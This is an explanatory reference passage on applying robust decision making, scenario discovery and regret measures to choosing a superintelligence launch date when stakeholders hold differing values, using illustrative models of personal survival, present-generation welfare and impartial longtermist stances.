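# Robust AI strategy when stakeholders hold conflicting values

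## The problem of choosing an AI policy without shared odds or shared values

Robust decision making (RDM), scenario discovery and info-gap analysis help people choose a policy when they cannot agree on how likely the possible outcomes are. In RDM, analysts test policies in many imagined futures, find where the policies fail and revise them. Scenario discovery, often a step in RDM, uses statistics to find the few conditions that best separate the futures in which a policy fails from those in which it succeeds. Info-gap analysis starts from a best estimate and ranks policies by how wrong that estimate can be before they miss a required level of performance. Planners have applied such methods to rivers, coastlines and climate policy.

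AI policy seems an obvious next use for these methods. Governments and companies have to decide how to handle the possible arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, and nobody can measure in advance the chance that it ends in catastrophe. An elderly heart patient, a public health official and a donor concerned mainly with people not yet born may also want different things from the technology, even if they agree on every fact about it. Better forecasting would not remove that conflict, and it is much less clear that the methods can handle it.

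### Deep uncertainty

Both difficulties fall under the term "deep uncertainty". *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the American research institute RAND, applies the term when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: how the system works, how likely its possible states are, and how to value the outcomes.

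Because the RAND definition includes a clause about values, two people who agree on every probability but rank the outcomes differently are in deep uncertainty. By contrast, the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk and uncertainty concerns only odds. He used "uncertainty" for unknowns that numerical probabilities describe poorly.

Researchers cannot yet study the AI systems that matter most, because nobody knows which designs will produce them, so they argue about whether today's safety methods will carry over. People also disagree about the odds of disaster. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) cites Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who put the launch risk (the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone) close to certainty, and others who would halt development indefinitely over a chance of one in ten. These two camps can want much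 the same policy despite their different estimates. Methods for finding robust strategies rely on cases like this, where parties can agree on what to do without agreeing on why.

### Three standards for judging outcomes

Disagreement about values takes many forms, but three standards, called value stances here, cover much of the argument over superintelligence.

An actor who takes the personal survival stance counts only their own remaining life. For a seventy-year-old teacher with a failing heart, superintelligence might produce a treatment in time, or it might kill the teacher along with everyone else, but heart disease will probably kill the teacher within twenty years anyway. A healthy twenty-year-old student with the same stance can wait for a safer launch. Bostrom therefore expects the old and the sick to prefer earlier dates than the young, other things being equal. Beliefs about the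 odds matter as much as age. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Häggström, who is 58, describes the AI race as a threat to his own prospects of reaching 65 and finds the case for acceleration "abhorrent".

The humanity's welfare stance counts the lives and wellbeing of everyone alive today. A health official might hold it, giving equal weight to the teacher, the student and the other eight billion people now living. Philosophers call this kind of view person-affecting. It values making people's lives go well, but not bringing more people into existence. On such a view, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the philosophy paper *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a lack of future lives "would not be such a loss". The official would still consider extinction terrible, because it would kill everyone alive.

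A donor who pays for work on preventing human extinction may go further and hold the stance of impartial value, which gives equal weight to everyone who may ever live. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, state the underlying premise that the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. Unlike the official, the donor therefore scales the stakes of extinction with the number of future people. That number could be astronomical, so a small change in the chance of extinction can outweigh nearly everything else for the donor.

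Real actors, including governments, mix these stances. Bostrom gives the example of an old person who would gain from an early launch but wants a later one for the sake of a grandchild, and notes that people may also care about future generations, or about profit and glory. Binder (2021) supposes, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with the breadth of human ability), that most actors care more about their own survival, or that of their ideals or descendants, than about humanity's, and will therefore run larger risks than would be best for humanity. The pure stances are useful as extreme cases, because a policy that the teacher, the official and the donor could all accept would probably suit most people in between.

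### The choices at issue

Besides a date, they have to choose how fast development should go, which a government can influence by subsidising or restricting chips, data centres and research. They also have to decide whether developers should pause between building a superintelligent system and deploying it, so that researchers can examine the system itself instead of its weaker predecessors.

A regulator could also make release conditional on tests, and decide beforehand which results permit a launch and which require more work. This would be an adaptive policy, which states in advance which observations will change the course of action, and how. Yudkowsky and Soares want something much stricter, an international ban covering advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better algorithms. A final option is to prepare for crises, for example with emergency plans and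 the means to shut down a dangerous system, which could be worthwhile whatever the launch date.

Most of these measures can be combined. A country might develop AI quickly, pause before deployment, test during the pause and prepare for the worst throughout. People who reject each other's favourite measure may therefore still agree on a package.

### Robust across futures, or across values

A policy is robust if it performs acceptably over a wide range of futures, value stances or both. A "future" here is one complete set of assumptions about the uncertain quantities, used as input to a model. A policy can be robust across futures without being robust across values.

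The figures in the following table are this reference's own illustrations, not forecasts. Suppose there are only two policies: launch superintelligence in ten years, or in fifty. The launch risk at ten years is 10 percent in future A and 20 percent in future B. At fifty years it is 2 percent in both. The teacher has a 70 percent chance of living ten more years and no chance of living fifty. Of everyone alive today, 90 percent would live ten years and 50 percent would live fifty. The scores for the teacher and the official are the chance of living until the launch multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well. The donor's score is the chance that humanity survives the launch. The scores leave out every other danger.

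| Value stance | What the score measures, in percent | Launch in 10 years: future A / B | Launch in 50 years: future A / B | Acceptability bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal survival (teacher) | Chance of living past the launch | 63 / 56 | 0 / 0 | 50 |
| Humanity's welfare (official) | Expected share of people now alive who live past the launch | 81 / 72 | 49 / 49 | 60 |
| Impartial value (donor) | Chance that humanity survives the launch | 90 / 80 | 98 / 98 | 95 |

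The acceptability bar is the minimum performance a stakeholder will accept. The economist Herbert Simon used the term "satisficing" for choosing to meet such a bar rather than to get the highest possible score. Launching in ten years meets the bar for the teacher and the official in both futures, so it is robust across futures on either of their stances, but it misses the donor's bar in both. Waiting fifty years meets the donor's bar in both futures and misses the bar for the teacher and the official in both.

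No verdict in the table changes between future A and future B, so the three people would still disagree even if a perfect study told them which future they were in. Facts can matter to disputes about values, though. If we add a future in which the launch risk at ten years is only 3 percent, the ten-year launch scores 68, 87 and 97, which is enough for all three. Because a conflict of values can be severe in some futures and vanish in others, it is useful to know which.

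Regret measures something else: how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the same future and value stance. In the notation of Lempert and colleagues, with *j* for the policy, *f* for the future and *m* for the standard of value,

Regret*ₘ*(*j*, *f*) = max over all policies *j′* of Performance*ₘ*(*j′*, *f*) − Performance*ₘ*(*j*, *f*).

For the donor, the ten-year launch has a regret of 98 − 90 = 8 points in future A and 98 − 80 = 18 in future B. For the teacher and the official its regret is zero, because the only alternative is worse for them. Regret and the bar can give different answers, because regret compares a policy with the best one available, while the bar is set by what a stakeholder needs. If the donor had set the bar at 75, the ten-year launch would be acceptable in both futures despite the 18 points of regret in future B. If the teacher had set it at 60, no available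 policy would meet it in future B, even though the ten-year launch has zero regret for the teacher.

Lempert and colleagues found the same split on a larger scale in the RAND study, which used global sustainable development as its test problem. One policy they tried, Slight Speed-Up, raised by one percentage point the rate at which economies reduce pollution per unit of output, or pollution intensity. They scored it in 121 futures that differed in economic growth and in how fast pollution would fall without any policy. Regret was mild in almost all futures when the score counted income and length of life in rich countries. But when the score covered the whole world and included the environment, regret was overwhelming in futures where the economy grew faster than pollution intensity fell. Each of the 16 fixed policies they examined failed badly over a wide range of futures on at least one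 of four such scores.

Those four scores differed only in how they weighted income, longevity and environmental health. The teacher's and the donor's values differ more than that, so the RAND result probably understates how hard it is to choose an AI policy.

### Predicting first or testing first

In standard decision analysis, often summed up as "predict, then act", the parties first agree on a probability for each future and a value for each outcome. They then multiply the two, add up the products for each policy and pick the policy with the highest total. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (2013), Lempert, Popper and colleagues argue that policymakers who face a deeply uncertain future need more than this. The analysis may stall at the first step because the parties cannot agree on the assumptions, and a policy tuned to the best guess may do badly when the guess is wrong.

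In the table, the best policy depends on how much weight each stance gets. If futures A and B are equally likely and the three stances get equal weight, launching in ten years beats waiting fifty years by 74 points to 49. If the donor's stance instead gets 80 percent of the weight and the others 10 percent each, waiting wins by 83 to 82. The calculation produces a winner either way, but the disagreement over values has become a disagreement over weights, which is harder to notice.

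RDM and related methods reverse this order by starting with the policies. Analysts run each policy through hundreds to millions of futures, according to Lempert and colleagues, look for cases in which it fails by any stakeholder's standard, and then try to repair it. Nobody has to commit to a probability at the start. Judgements about likelihood come later and are narrower, covering only whether the futures in which a policy fails are plausible enough to be worth guarding against.

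Preferring robustness is itself a choice, and it suits some people better than others. Lempert and colleagues concede that someone dissatisfied with the present may care most about the few futures that offer a huge gain, and regard missing them as the real failure. They have entrepreneurs and aggrieved leaders in mind, but the description also fits the teacher with the failing heart.

They also do not promise a policy that pleases everyone. They expect that decision makers will rarely find one that does well in every plausible future by every relevant standard. They want those who settle for less to at least know which futures and values they have treated as unimportant, though this is little comfort to the people who hold those values.

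The RAND study could not show how such people would react, because a handful of researchers had written the four scores and colleagues at RAND stood in for the stakeholders. Lempert and colleagues wrote that others still had to demonstrate that real opponents who work through such an exercise move towards a common view, and that the result persuades people who took no part in it. For AI, then, the evidence has to show whether these methods can find policies that are good enough by the standards of people with different values, and whether those people accept such a policy when analysts present it to them.

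## How each value stance sets the time to launch superintelligence

A choice between ten years and fifty is too coarse to show why the teacher, the official and the donor disagree. Suppose they can pick any date, and that each year they wait makes the launch safer because researchers keep working on safety. Waiting also has a drawback, which depends on the value stance. The teacher may die before the launch. The official has to count everyone now alive who dies before it. For the donor, the main danger is that a nuclear war or an engineered disease wipes out humanity first.

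In this reference's worked example, which is an illustration and not a forecast, launch risk is 50 percent today and falls at a continuous rate of 10 percent a year. The starting figure is somewhat pessimistic. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, many people put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent. But that figure covers future AI advances in general, and an immediate launch could well be riskier.

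### Binder's model and the donor's date

In Binder's model, launching superintelligence either helps humanity achieve its full potential or drives it extinct. Until the launch, humanity faces extinction from other causes at a rate *d*. The only aim is to maximise the chance of the good result. This aim fits the donor fairly well, because the people who might live after a successful launch vastly outnumber those alive during the wait.

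To get the good result, humanity has to survive the wait and then survive the launch. If *L*(*t*) is the launch risk at time *t*, the chance of doing both is

*W*(*t*) = e^(−*dt*) × (1 − *L*(*t*)).

If launch risk falls at rate *r*, a short further delay improves the chance of a good launch at the rate *rL*. It also exposes humanity to extinction from other causes, which costs *d*(1 − *L*). Waiting pays while the first quantity is larger than the second. They are equal when

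*L* = *d* / (*d* + *r*),

and at that launch risk the donor should stop waiting. The starting risk does not appear in this threshold. It affects only how long launch risk takes to get there.

With Binder's illustrative figures, *d* = 0.1 percent and *r* = 10 percent a year, the threshold is about 1 percent. If launch risk starts at 50 percent, the donor waits 39 years. In the first year, waiting lowers launch risk by about five percentage points and adds only 0.05 points of risk from other dangers. By year 39, the reduction and the added risk are each about 0.1 points a year.

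If *d* is 1 percent instead, the threshold rises to 9 percent and the wait shrinks to 17 years. Two donors with identical values can therefore favor launch dates 22 years apart because they disagree about the risk of nuclear war and engineered diseases.

McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay tends to lower total existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential) if AI risk is high relative to the sum of the other risks, and to raise it otherwise. In Binder's formula, the speed of safety progress also matters. If research stopped making a launch safer, *r* would be zero and delay could only do harm, however dangerous the launch. McAleese also warns that launch risk could rise during a delay, for example because of war or because computing hardware keeps improving while AI development stands still.

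McAleese expects advanced synthetic biology and nanotechnology to raise the background rate, which would favour an earlier launch. As long as *d* stays above some minimum, Binder's donor eventually launches even if the system remains very dangerous, because humanity would otherwise be certain to die out.

Binder argues that sharing a safety technique can make extinction more likely, because actors accept different levels of risk. Suppose a government that would launch at a 40 percent risk has one year left in office, and its successor would wait until the risk fell to 1 percent. The risk today is 50 percent, so the first government does not launch. If researchers then publish a technique that cuts the risk to 35 percent, it launches, and humanity faces a 35 percent risk instead of the 1 percent it would have faced under the successor.

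### Life expectancy and the official's date

The official cares about how long people now alive can expect to live. Bostrom begins with a bare choice between launching today and never launching. Without superintelligence, he puts the average remaining life expectancy at 40 years, which is roughly the global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). After a successful launch, he supposes that medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. That corresponds to some 1,400 years of life. Launching with a risk *x* of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if

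(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any launch risk below about 97 percent.

The 97 percent limit is easy to misuse. When a reader objected to it, Bostrom replied that the model shows only what happens to life expectancy, and that calling a 97 percent risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading, though the table of these limits in his paper is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". The limit also depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit would drop to 33 percent.

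Bostrom adds in a footnote that the risk can represent the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch certain to kill 97 percent of people then scores the same as one with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. An official who only adds up years of life has no reason to prefer either, but the donor has a very strong reason to prefer the first, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants.

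The choice between now and never also leaves out the option of launching later. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before a successful launch and *m*₁ the rate afterwards. In Bostrom's timing model, expected years of life with a launch at time *t* are

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *L*(*t*)) / *m*₁.

The first term is the number of years people expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of being alive at the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the life expectancy that follows. Setting the derivative to zero and cancelling e^(−*m*₀*t*) leaves

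*m*₁ − *m*₀ + (*m*₀ + *r*)*L* = 0, so *L* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

For the official, *m*₀ is 1/40 and *m*₁ is 1/1,400, which gives a threshold of 19 percent and a wait of 9.5 years. Bostrom gets 9.4 years because he reduces the risk by 10 percent each year, while the worked example uses a continuous rate. At the threshold, a year's delay removes about 1.9 percentage points of launch risk. But 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and each loses a chance of about 81 percent at a very long life, a loss of 2.0 points overall. The extra year of life before the launch makes up the small difference. Life expectancy is 40 years with no launch, 700 with a launch today and about 900 with a launch at the best time.

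The formula also connects the models. When *r* is zero, it gives 97 percent again, because waiting achieves nothing and the choice is between launching now and never launching. When *m*₁ is zero and the extinction rate *d* replaces *m*₀, it becomes Binder's threshold. The official and the donor can use the same reasoning and still choose launch dates decades apart, because they count different losses during the wait.

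### The teacher, the student and the whole example

For the personal survival stance, only *m*₀ changes. Self-interest favours a hurried launch only for people who expect to die fairly soon. If the teacher has 15 expected years left, the best time to launch is in 2.3 years, when the risk falls to the teacher's threshold of 40 percent. Waiting until then instead of launching today raises the teacher's life expectancy only slightly, from 700 years to 726. A student with 60 expected years left would wait 13 years, until the risk fell to 14 percent, which is longer than the official would wait.

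These figures assume that people die at a constant rate, which is a poor assumption for the official. With an average of 40 years remaining, the model implies that 2.5 percent of people now alive die each year. But Bostrom also puts current deaths at 170,000 a day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of eight billion people. The rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but for the first couple of decades far fewer would die during a delay than the model implies, so a more realistic calculation would give the official a later date. The student's case changes even more, because a healthy twenty-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. For now, delay barely raises the student's risk of dying.

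The worked example keeps the constant rates because they make the sums easy to check. The following table also shows the waits if launch risk starts at 10 percent instead of 50.

| Who decides | Yearly loss from waiting | Launch risk at which they stop waiting | Wait from 50 percent | Wait from 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (personal survival, 15 expected years) | 6.7% chance of dying | 40% | 2.3 years | None |
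| Official (humanity's welfare, 40 expected years) | 2.5% of people now alive | 19% | 9.5 years | None |
| Donor (impartial value), *d* = 1% | 1% chance of extinction | 9% | 17 years | 1 year |
| Donor (impartial value), *d* = 0.1% | 0.1% chance of extinction | 1% | 39 years | 23 years |

If launch risk starts at 10 percent and the background extinction rate is 1 percent, the teacher and the official launch at once and the donor launches a year later, so they barely disagree. With a background rate of 0.1 percent, the donor waits 23 years. The size of the dispute about values therefore depends on the background extinction rate, which nobody knows how to measure. This rate also affects the official. If launch risk starts at 50 percent, adding a 1 percent extinction rate to the official's 2.5 percent shortens the official's wait to 6.8 years.

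The best launch date is later when safety progress is moderate than when it is very slow or very fast. With a starting risk of 50 percent, Bostrom's best date is immediately if researchers reduce the risk by 1 percent a year, because waiting then achieves too little to justify the delay. It is after 9.4 years if they reduce the risk by 10 percent a year, and after 3.9 years if they halve it every year, because a short wait then removes most of the risk. These figures assume a constant rate, but Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers can study the finished system, and he models pauses and safety tests at that stage separately.

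The exact length of life after a launch matters much less here than it does for the 97 percent figure, as long as it is very long. Even if a successful launch made people immortal, the official's threshold would rise only from 19 to 20 percent. But if it raised life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 7 percent and the official would wait 20 years. The case for an early date therefore depends on superintelligence defeating ageing, not just improving medicine somewhat.

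### Impatience, better lives and caution

The calculations so far give a year of life in the distant future the same weight as the next year. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3 percent a year, to represent people who care less about what happens later. Adding this rate to the formula's denominator lowers the threshold. With a starting risk of 50 percent and yearly safety progress of 10 percent, the best wait before launch grows from 9.4 to 11.3 years.

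Discounting has a much bigger effect on the choice between launching now and never launching. At a 3 percent discount rate, 1,400 years of life have a present value of about 33 years, and the 40 years without superintelligence are worth about 18. This lowers the highest risk at which launching beats never launching from 97 percent to 44 percent. So in Bostrom's tables, someone who faces a 50 percent risk and expects no safety progress should launch at once if they don't discount the future, and never launch if they do.

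Superintelligence might make life better as well as longer. If a year after the launch is worth twice as much as a year now, the wait in the discounted model falls to 6.7 years. A higher discount rate can then shorten the wait, because delay also postpones the better life. Raising the rate from 1.5 to 5 percent shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years if quality of life doubles, but lengthens it from 10.4 to 12.5 years if quality stays the same.

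Most people are also more cautious with their lives than these sums imply. As Bostrom notes, few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them on the spot. He represents this caution with a standard utility function,

*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1−*γ*) / (1 − *γ*),

in which *x* is the discounted, quality-adjusted length of life and a higher *γ* means more aversion to risk. Bostrom takes *γ* = 0.26 from health economics, where researchers have estimated how people value extra years. The wait goes up from 6.7 years to 8.4, and the launch then carries a risk of 20.6 percent. With *γ* = 0.35, at the high end of his range, it is 9.0 years.

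For this starting risk and rate of progress, none of the three adjustments moves the official's date by more than about five years, which leaves it far from the donor's 39. It is less clear that the estimates of *γ* are reliable enough for this decision, since nobody has ever had to choose between an ordinary life and a 50 percent chance of one lasting centuries.

### Who gains from an earlier date

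The official's average combines the conflicting interests of people now alive. Bostrom argues that the poor and the miserable, like the old and the sick, should prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose if it fails and more to gain in quality of life if it succeeds. In his discounted model, someone whose life would be ten times as good after the launch waits 4.1 years, while someone whose life would be twice as good waits 6.7 years.

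Many people think that public policy should give extra weight to the interests of the worse off, a view known as prioritarianism. Bostrom concludes that this would make the best launch date earlier. He argues that people in poor countries have fewer remaining years of life than people in rich countries, and so less time to wait, although their younger populations narrow the gap.

The launch date depends on who counts as worse off. Extra weight for people with few years left favors the old and makes the date earlier. If the worse off are instead those who have lived the fewest years so far, the young get the extra weight and the date tends to be later. Bostrom rejects this second view with an example. A ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a drug, and there is only one dose. It seems implausible that the ten-year-old has the stronger claim merely for having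 lived less.

Bostrom spends longer on the idea that a life is like a cup, full at about seventy, after which further years add little. Anyone who believes this should want a much later launch, since an early one could deprive the young of the decades they would normally get, and the centuries they might gain would count for little. Bostrom thinks the intuition comes from the illness and loneliness that often accompany old age, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Their answers suggest that old people value staying alive, but because the question concerned one year of ordinary life, the answers are little evidence of how anyone would value a thousandth year.

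### Future people and other concerns

The official's and the teacher's dates leave out everyone not yet born. Bostrom acknowledges this limit. He had planned to analyse which timing would minimise existential risk, but left that for future work that he says "might never get done". Häggström calls this statement a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere results of a calculation, while policymakers may still act on them. Bostrom does write that his analysis implies no particular policy. But he also writes, without that qualification, that the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence is surgery for a fatal illness. Häggström's complaint seems fair here, because surgery puts only the patient at risk, while a failed launch would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from ever living.

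Even modest concern for future people changes the launch date a good deal. One reader of Bostrom's post reran the simple timing model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent and yearly safety progress of 10 percent, launching after eight months maximizes the life expectancy of people now alive. Those willing to make the sacrifice would wait 11 years, which lowers the launch risk from about 19 percent to 6 percent and still leaves them a life expectancy of about a thousand years. They can wait that much longer because life expectancy changes slowly around its peak.

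People now alive also want things besides a long life. In a comment on the same post, Jan Kulveit lists some that the calculation misses, such as happy lives for their children, a world that does not end, and a world they can understand. Bostrom had judged that concern for relatives might roughly cancel out, because young people would want to launch sooner for their grandparents' sake and old people would want to wait for their grandchildren's. That may be right for relatives already alive, but as Häggström points out, it does not cover his concern for future generations.

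In his reply to Kulveit, Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He said he would not defend the paper's stance as the correct one, and that it might be one component of a more plausible view. On that reading, 9.5 years is how long an official would wait if they cared only about how long people now alive will live. An actual health official, who has grandchildren and cares somewhat about humanity's future, would probably wait longer.

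Häggström's remaining objection is that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He thinks a launch should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom told Kulveit that one can work out how a choice would affect people's interests without settling who should make it, much as a patient can study the odds before deciding on an operation. The demand for consent has wide support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* recounts that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and "strong public buy-in". For those who share this view, a launch on the official's best date, at exactly 19 percent risk, would still be wrong if most people had not agreed to it.

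## Robust decision making step by step

The teacher would launch superintelligence in 2.3 years, the official in 9.5 and the donor in 39. Each of these dates is best for one person under one set of assumptions. Someone choosing a single date for all three also needs to know how much each person would lose by it, and what happens if the assumptions are wrong. RDM is a procedure for finding this out.

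### The loop

The first step is framing, in which stakeholders and analysts list the uncertainties nobody controls, the policy levers, the relationships that connect policies to outcomes (usually a computer model), and the measures of success. Lempert (2021), in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, gives the example of a transport plan for the Sacramento region in California. Its levers were transport investments and more compact growth, and it had to meet goals for mobility, equity and greenhouse gas emissions by 2035. The uncertainties included the fuel efficiency of cars and how strongly people's driving responds to its cost. To connect policies to outcomes, the analysts fitted a simple model to the planning agency's model of travel demand.

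Next, the analysts generate futures that differ from one another as much as the evidence allows. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025), a book chapter on RDM, uses the example of carbon taxes and technology subsidies. The analysts used a model with thirty uncertain inputs and kept only combinations of inputs that reproduced the economic record from 1950 to 2000. From these they picked 1,611 that were as diverse as possible. Projected emissions for the middle of this century still differed by up to a factor of ten. Analysts studying the launch of superintelligence have no historical record with which to narrow the range of futures.

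The computer then runs every policy in every future, and analysts look for the conditions under which a policy fails, often using scenario discovery. In Sacramento, fuel efficiency was among the conditions that best separated success from failure. Once people know where a policy fails, they revise it, often by adding a planned response to something they might observe later, and test it again. They also compare the trade-offs among the remaining policies.

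Participants may have to return to the start after any of these steps, because a result can show that they left out a lever or a measure of success. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* calls this back-and-forth "deliberation with analysis". People decide what to compare and how to act on the comparisons the computer produces.

### Three launch dates in three futures

In this reference's worked example, the lever is the launch date, and the policies are each person's favourite delay. The relationships are the formulas for life expectancy and humanity's survival. Because the teacher and the official count years of life while the donor counts a probability, each score in the following table is a percentage of the best result that person could get from any date. It is a separate question whether 80 percent of one person's best is worth as much as 80 percent of another's.

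| Delay before launch | Teacher (personal survival) | Official (humanity's welfare) | Donor (impartial value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 years | 100 | 89 | 63 |
| 9.5 years | 84 | 100 | 84 |
| 39 years | 16 | 61 | 100 |

If everyone's acceptability bar is 80 percent, the 9.5-year delay passes for all three. At 90 percent, no delay passes for all three, even one not in the table, because the teacher's figure drops below 90 after about 7.5 years and the donor's doesn't reach 90 until about 13. The highest bar that any single delay can meet for all three is just under 84 percent.

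The compromise looks less attractive in the original units. Waiting 9.5 years cuts the teacher's life expectancy from 726 years to 607. For the donor, it gives humanity an 80 percent chance of survival, compared with 95 percent after a 39-year wait. A donor who insists on 95 percent, like the one in the opening example, would reject the compromise.

So far we have considered only one future, in which launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. We now add two more. In the low-risk future, launch risk starts at 10 percent and also falls by 10 percent a year. In the slow-progress future, it starts at 50 percent and falls by only 2 percent a year. Each cell of the next table lists the scores for the teacher, the official and the donor, in that order.

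| Delay before launch | Base future | Low-risk future | Slow-progress future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 years | 100 / 89 / 63 | 88 / 97 / 95 | 90 / 99 / 62 |
| 9.5 years | 84 / 100 / 84 | 57 / 85 / 98 | 63 / 94 / 69 |
| 39 years | 16 / 61 / 100 | 9 / 44 / 99 | 13 / 62 / 88 |

The 9.5-year compromise meets the 80 percent bar for everyone only in the base future. In the low-risk future, it makes the teacher wait for safety gains that hardly matter, and the 2.3-year delay meets the bar for everyone. In the slow-progress future, no delay does, because the teacher falls below 80 percent with a delay of less than five years, while the donor needs a delay of about 25 years to reach it.

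A revised policy can fix one of these failures. A regulator could promise to assess launch risk after 2.3 years, allow the launch if the risk is about 8 percent, as it would be in the low-risk future, and otherwise delay it until year 9.5. This adaptive policy passes the 80 percent bar for all three people in both the base and the low-risk future. It only works if someone can tell a launch risk of 8 percent from one of 40 percent, which nobody can currently do.

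In the slow-progress future, no choice of date will help, so the stakeholders need a different kind of option. If more money for safety research raised the rate of progress from 2 to 10 percent a year, that future would turn into the base future and the 9.5-year delay would work again. A person has to think of paying for research, because the computer can only show that all the dates fail.

### Three measures of robustness

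With three futures, people can read the results off a table. With thousands, they need a number that sums up how robust a policy is, and there are several to choose from. For a policy *j* tested in a set of futures *f*, the main ones are:

- Share of futures meeting the bar = (number of futures in which Performance(*j*, *f*) ≥ bar) / (number of futures tested)
- Worst case = min over *f* of Performance(*j*, *f*)
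- Maximum regret = max over *f* of Regret(*j*, *f*)

A robust policy has a high share, a high worst case or a low maximum regret. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), the last two criteria, which people often confuse, lead to the same choice only in special cases, because the worst case ignores how well other policies would have done.

The official's choice shows how much this can matter. The next table gives the official's life expectancy figures in years, adds an immediate launch as a fourth option, and uses a bar of 850 years.

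| Delay before launch | Base future | Low-risk future | Slow-progress future | Worst case | Maximum regret | Futures meeting the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 1,260 | 700 | 700 | 199 | 1 of 3 |
| 2.3 years | 799 | 1,219 | 693 | 693 | 100 | 1 of 3 |
| 9.5 years | 899 | 1,070 | 656 | 656 | 190 | 2 of 3 |
| 39 years | 548 | 552 | 432 | 432 | 708 | 0 of 3 |

To get the best worst case, the official should launch today. To keep maximum regret low, the official should wait 2.3 years, which is not the best choice in any of the three futures but is close to the best in each. To meet the bar as often as possible, the official should wait 9.5 years. These answers differ only because the definition of robustness changes, since the official's values and the futures stay the same.

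The result also depends on where the official sets the bar. If the official lowered it from 850 years to 680, launching today or waiting 2.3 years would meet it in all three futures, but waiting 9.5 years would meet it in only two.

Water planners have found the same kind of disagreement in real systems. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, compared measures in pairs and counted how often both ranked two policies in the same order. One of their cases was the water supply of southern Adelaide, Australia, with 72 plans for infrastructure such as desalination plants and rainwater tanks, evaluated across 125 scenarios. Worst case and maximum regret agreed on the order of only 46 percent of the pairs of plans, about as often as two random rankings would. Worst case and average performance agreed on 41 percent.

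The result was very different for flood protection at Lake Como in Italy, where the options were 19 rules for releasing water, compared across 28 climate scenarios. Worst case and maximum regret agreed on 98 percent of the pairs. McPhail and colleagues explain that measures tend to agree when the policy that does better in one future also does better in the others. If one policy beats another in every future, the choice of measure doesn't change their order. The official's best date changes from future to future, which is why the measures disagree about it.

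*How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (Herman, Reed and colleagues, 2015) compared two regret measures with two measures based on meeting a performance threshold. The choice of measure could change which plan ranked first, though the regret measures tended to agree with each other. Giuliani and Castelletti, whose 2016 study supplied the Lake Como policies, tried five classic measures, including the worst case, the best case, the average, and maximum regret. According to McPhail and colleagues, Giuliani and Castelletti concluded that a measure that does not fit the decision maker's preferences can make the system look worse than it is.

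Sometimes the disagreement affects only later decisions. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), maximum regret and average regret lead to similar climate policies until 2050, but to different dates for when the world should start removing more carbon dioxide than it emits. Policymakers acting now could leave that dispute for later. However, the study covers only regret measures and warns that a measure based on meeting a threshold might change the results more. Launching superintelligence also offers fewer chances to postpone the disagreement, because nobody can undo the launch.

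Another weakness of regret is that adding a bad option to the list can change the ranking of the others. Suppose policy X scores 60 in one future and 80 in another, while policy Y scores 75 and 70. The maximum regret is 15 for X and 10 for Y, so Y ranks first. Then policy Z is added, which scores 10 and 90. Nobody wants Z, but it raises the best possible score in the second future from 80 to 90. The maximum regret of Y rises to 20 while that of X stays at 15, so X now ranks first.

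*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) shows that this behaviour is widespread and raises the concern that it gives people a way to game the analysis. For instance, a company that wanted an early launch could propose options solely to increase the measured regret of its rivals' plans. The paper suggests measuring regret against the median option instead of the best one, which may make this harder. It also notes that both worst case and maximum regret usually depend on a handful of futures, so whoever chooses the futures has a lot of influence over the result. This makes it less appealing to do without probabilities.

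McPhail and colleagues recommend matching the measure to the decision. A city must not run out of water, so its planners should count the futures in which supply meets demand. If they worry about building expensive plants that nobody will need, regret is a better measure. The worse the consequences of failure, the more weight they should give to the worst futures. The donor can easily follow this last piece of advice, but it is little help to the teacher, for whom no measure is cautious because waiting too long is as deadly as a failed launch.

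### Keeping the objectives separate

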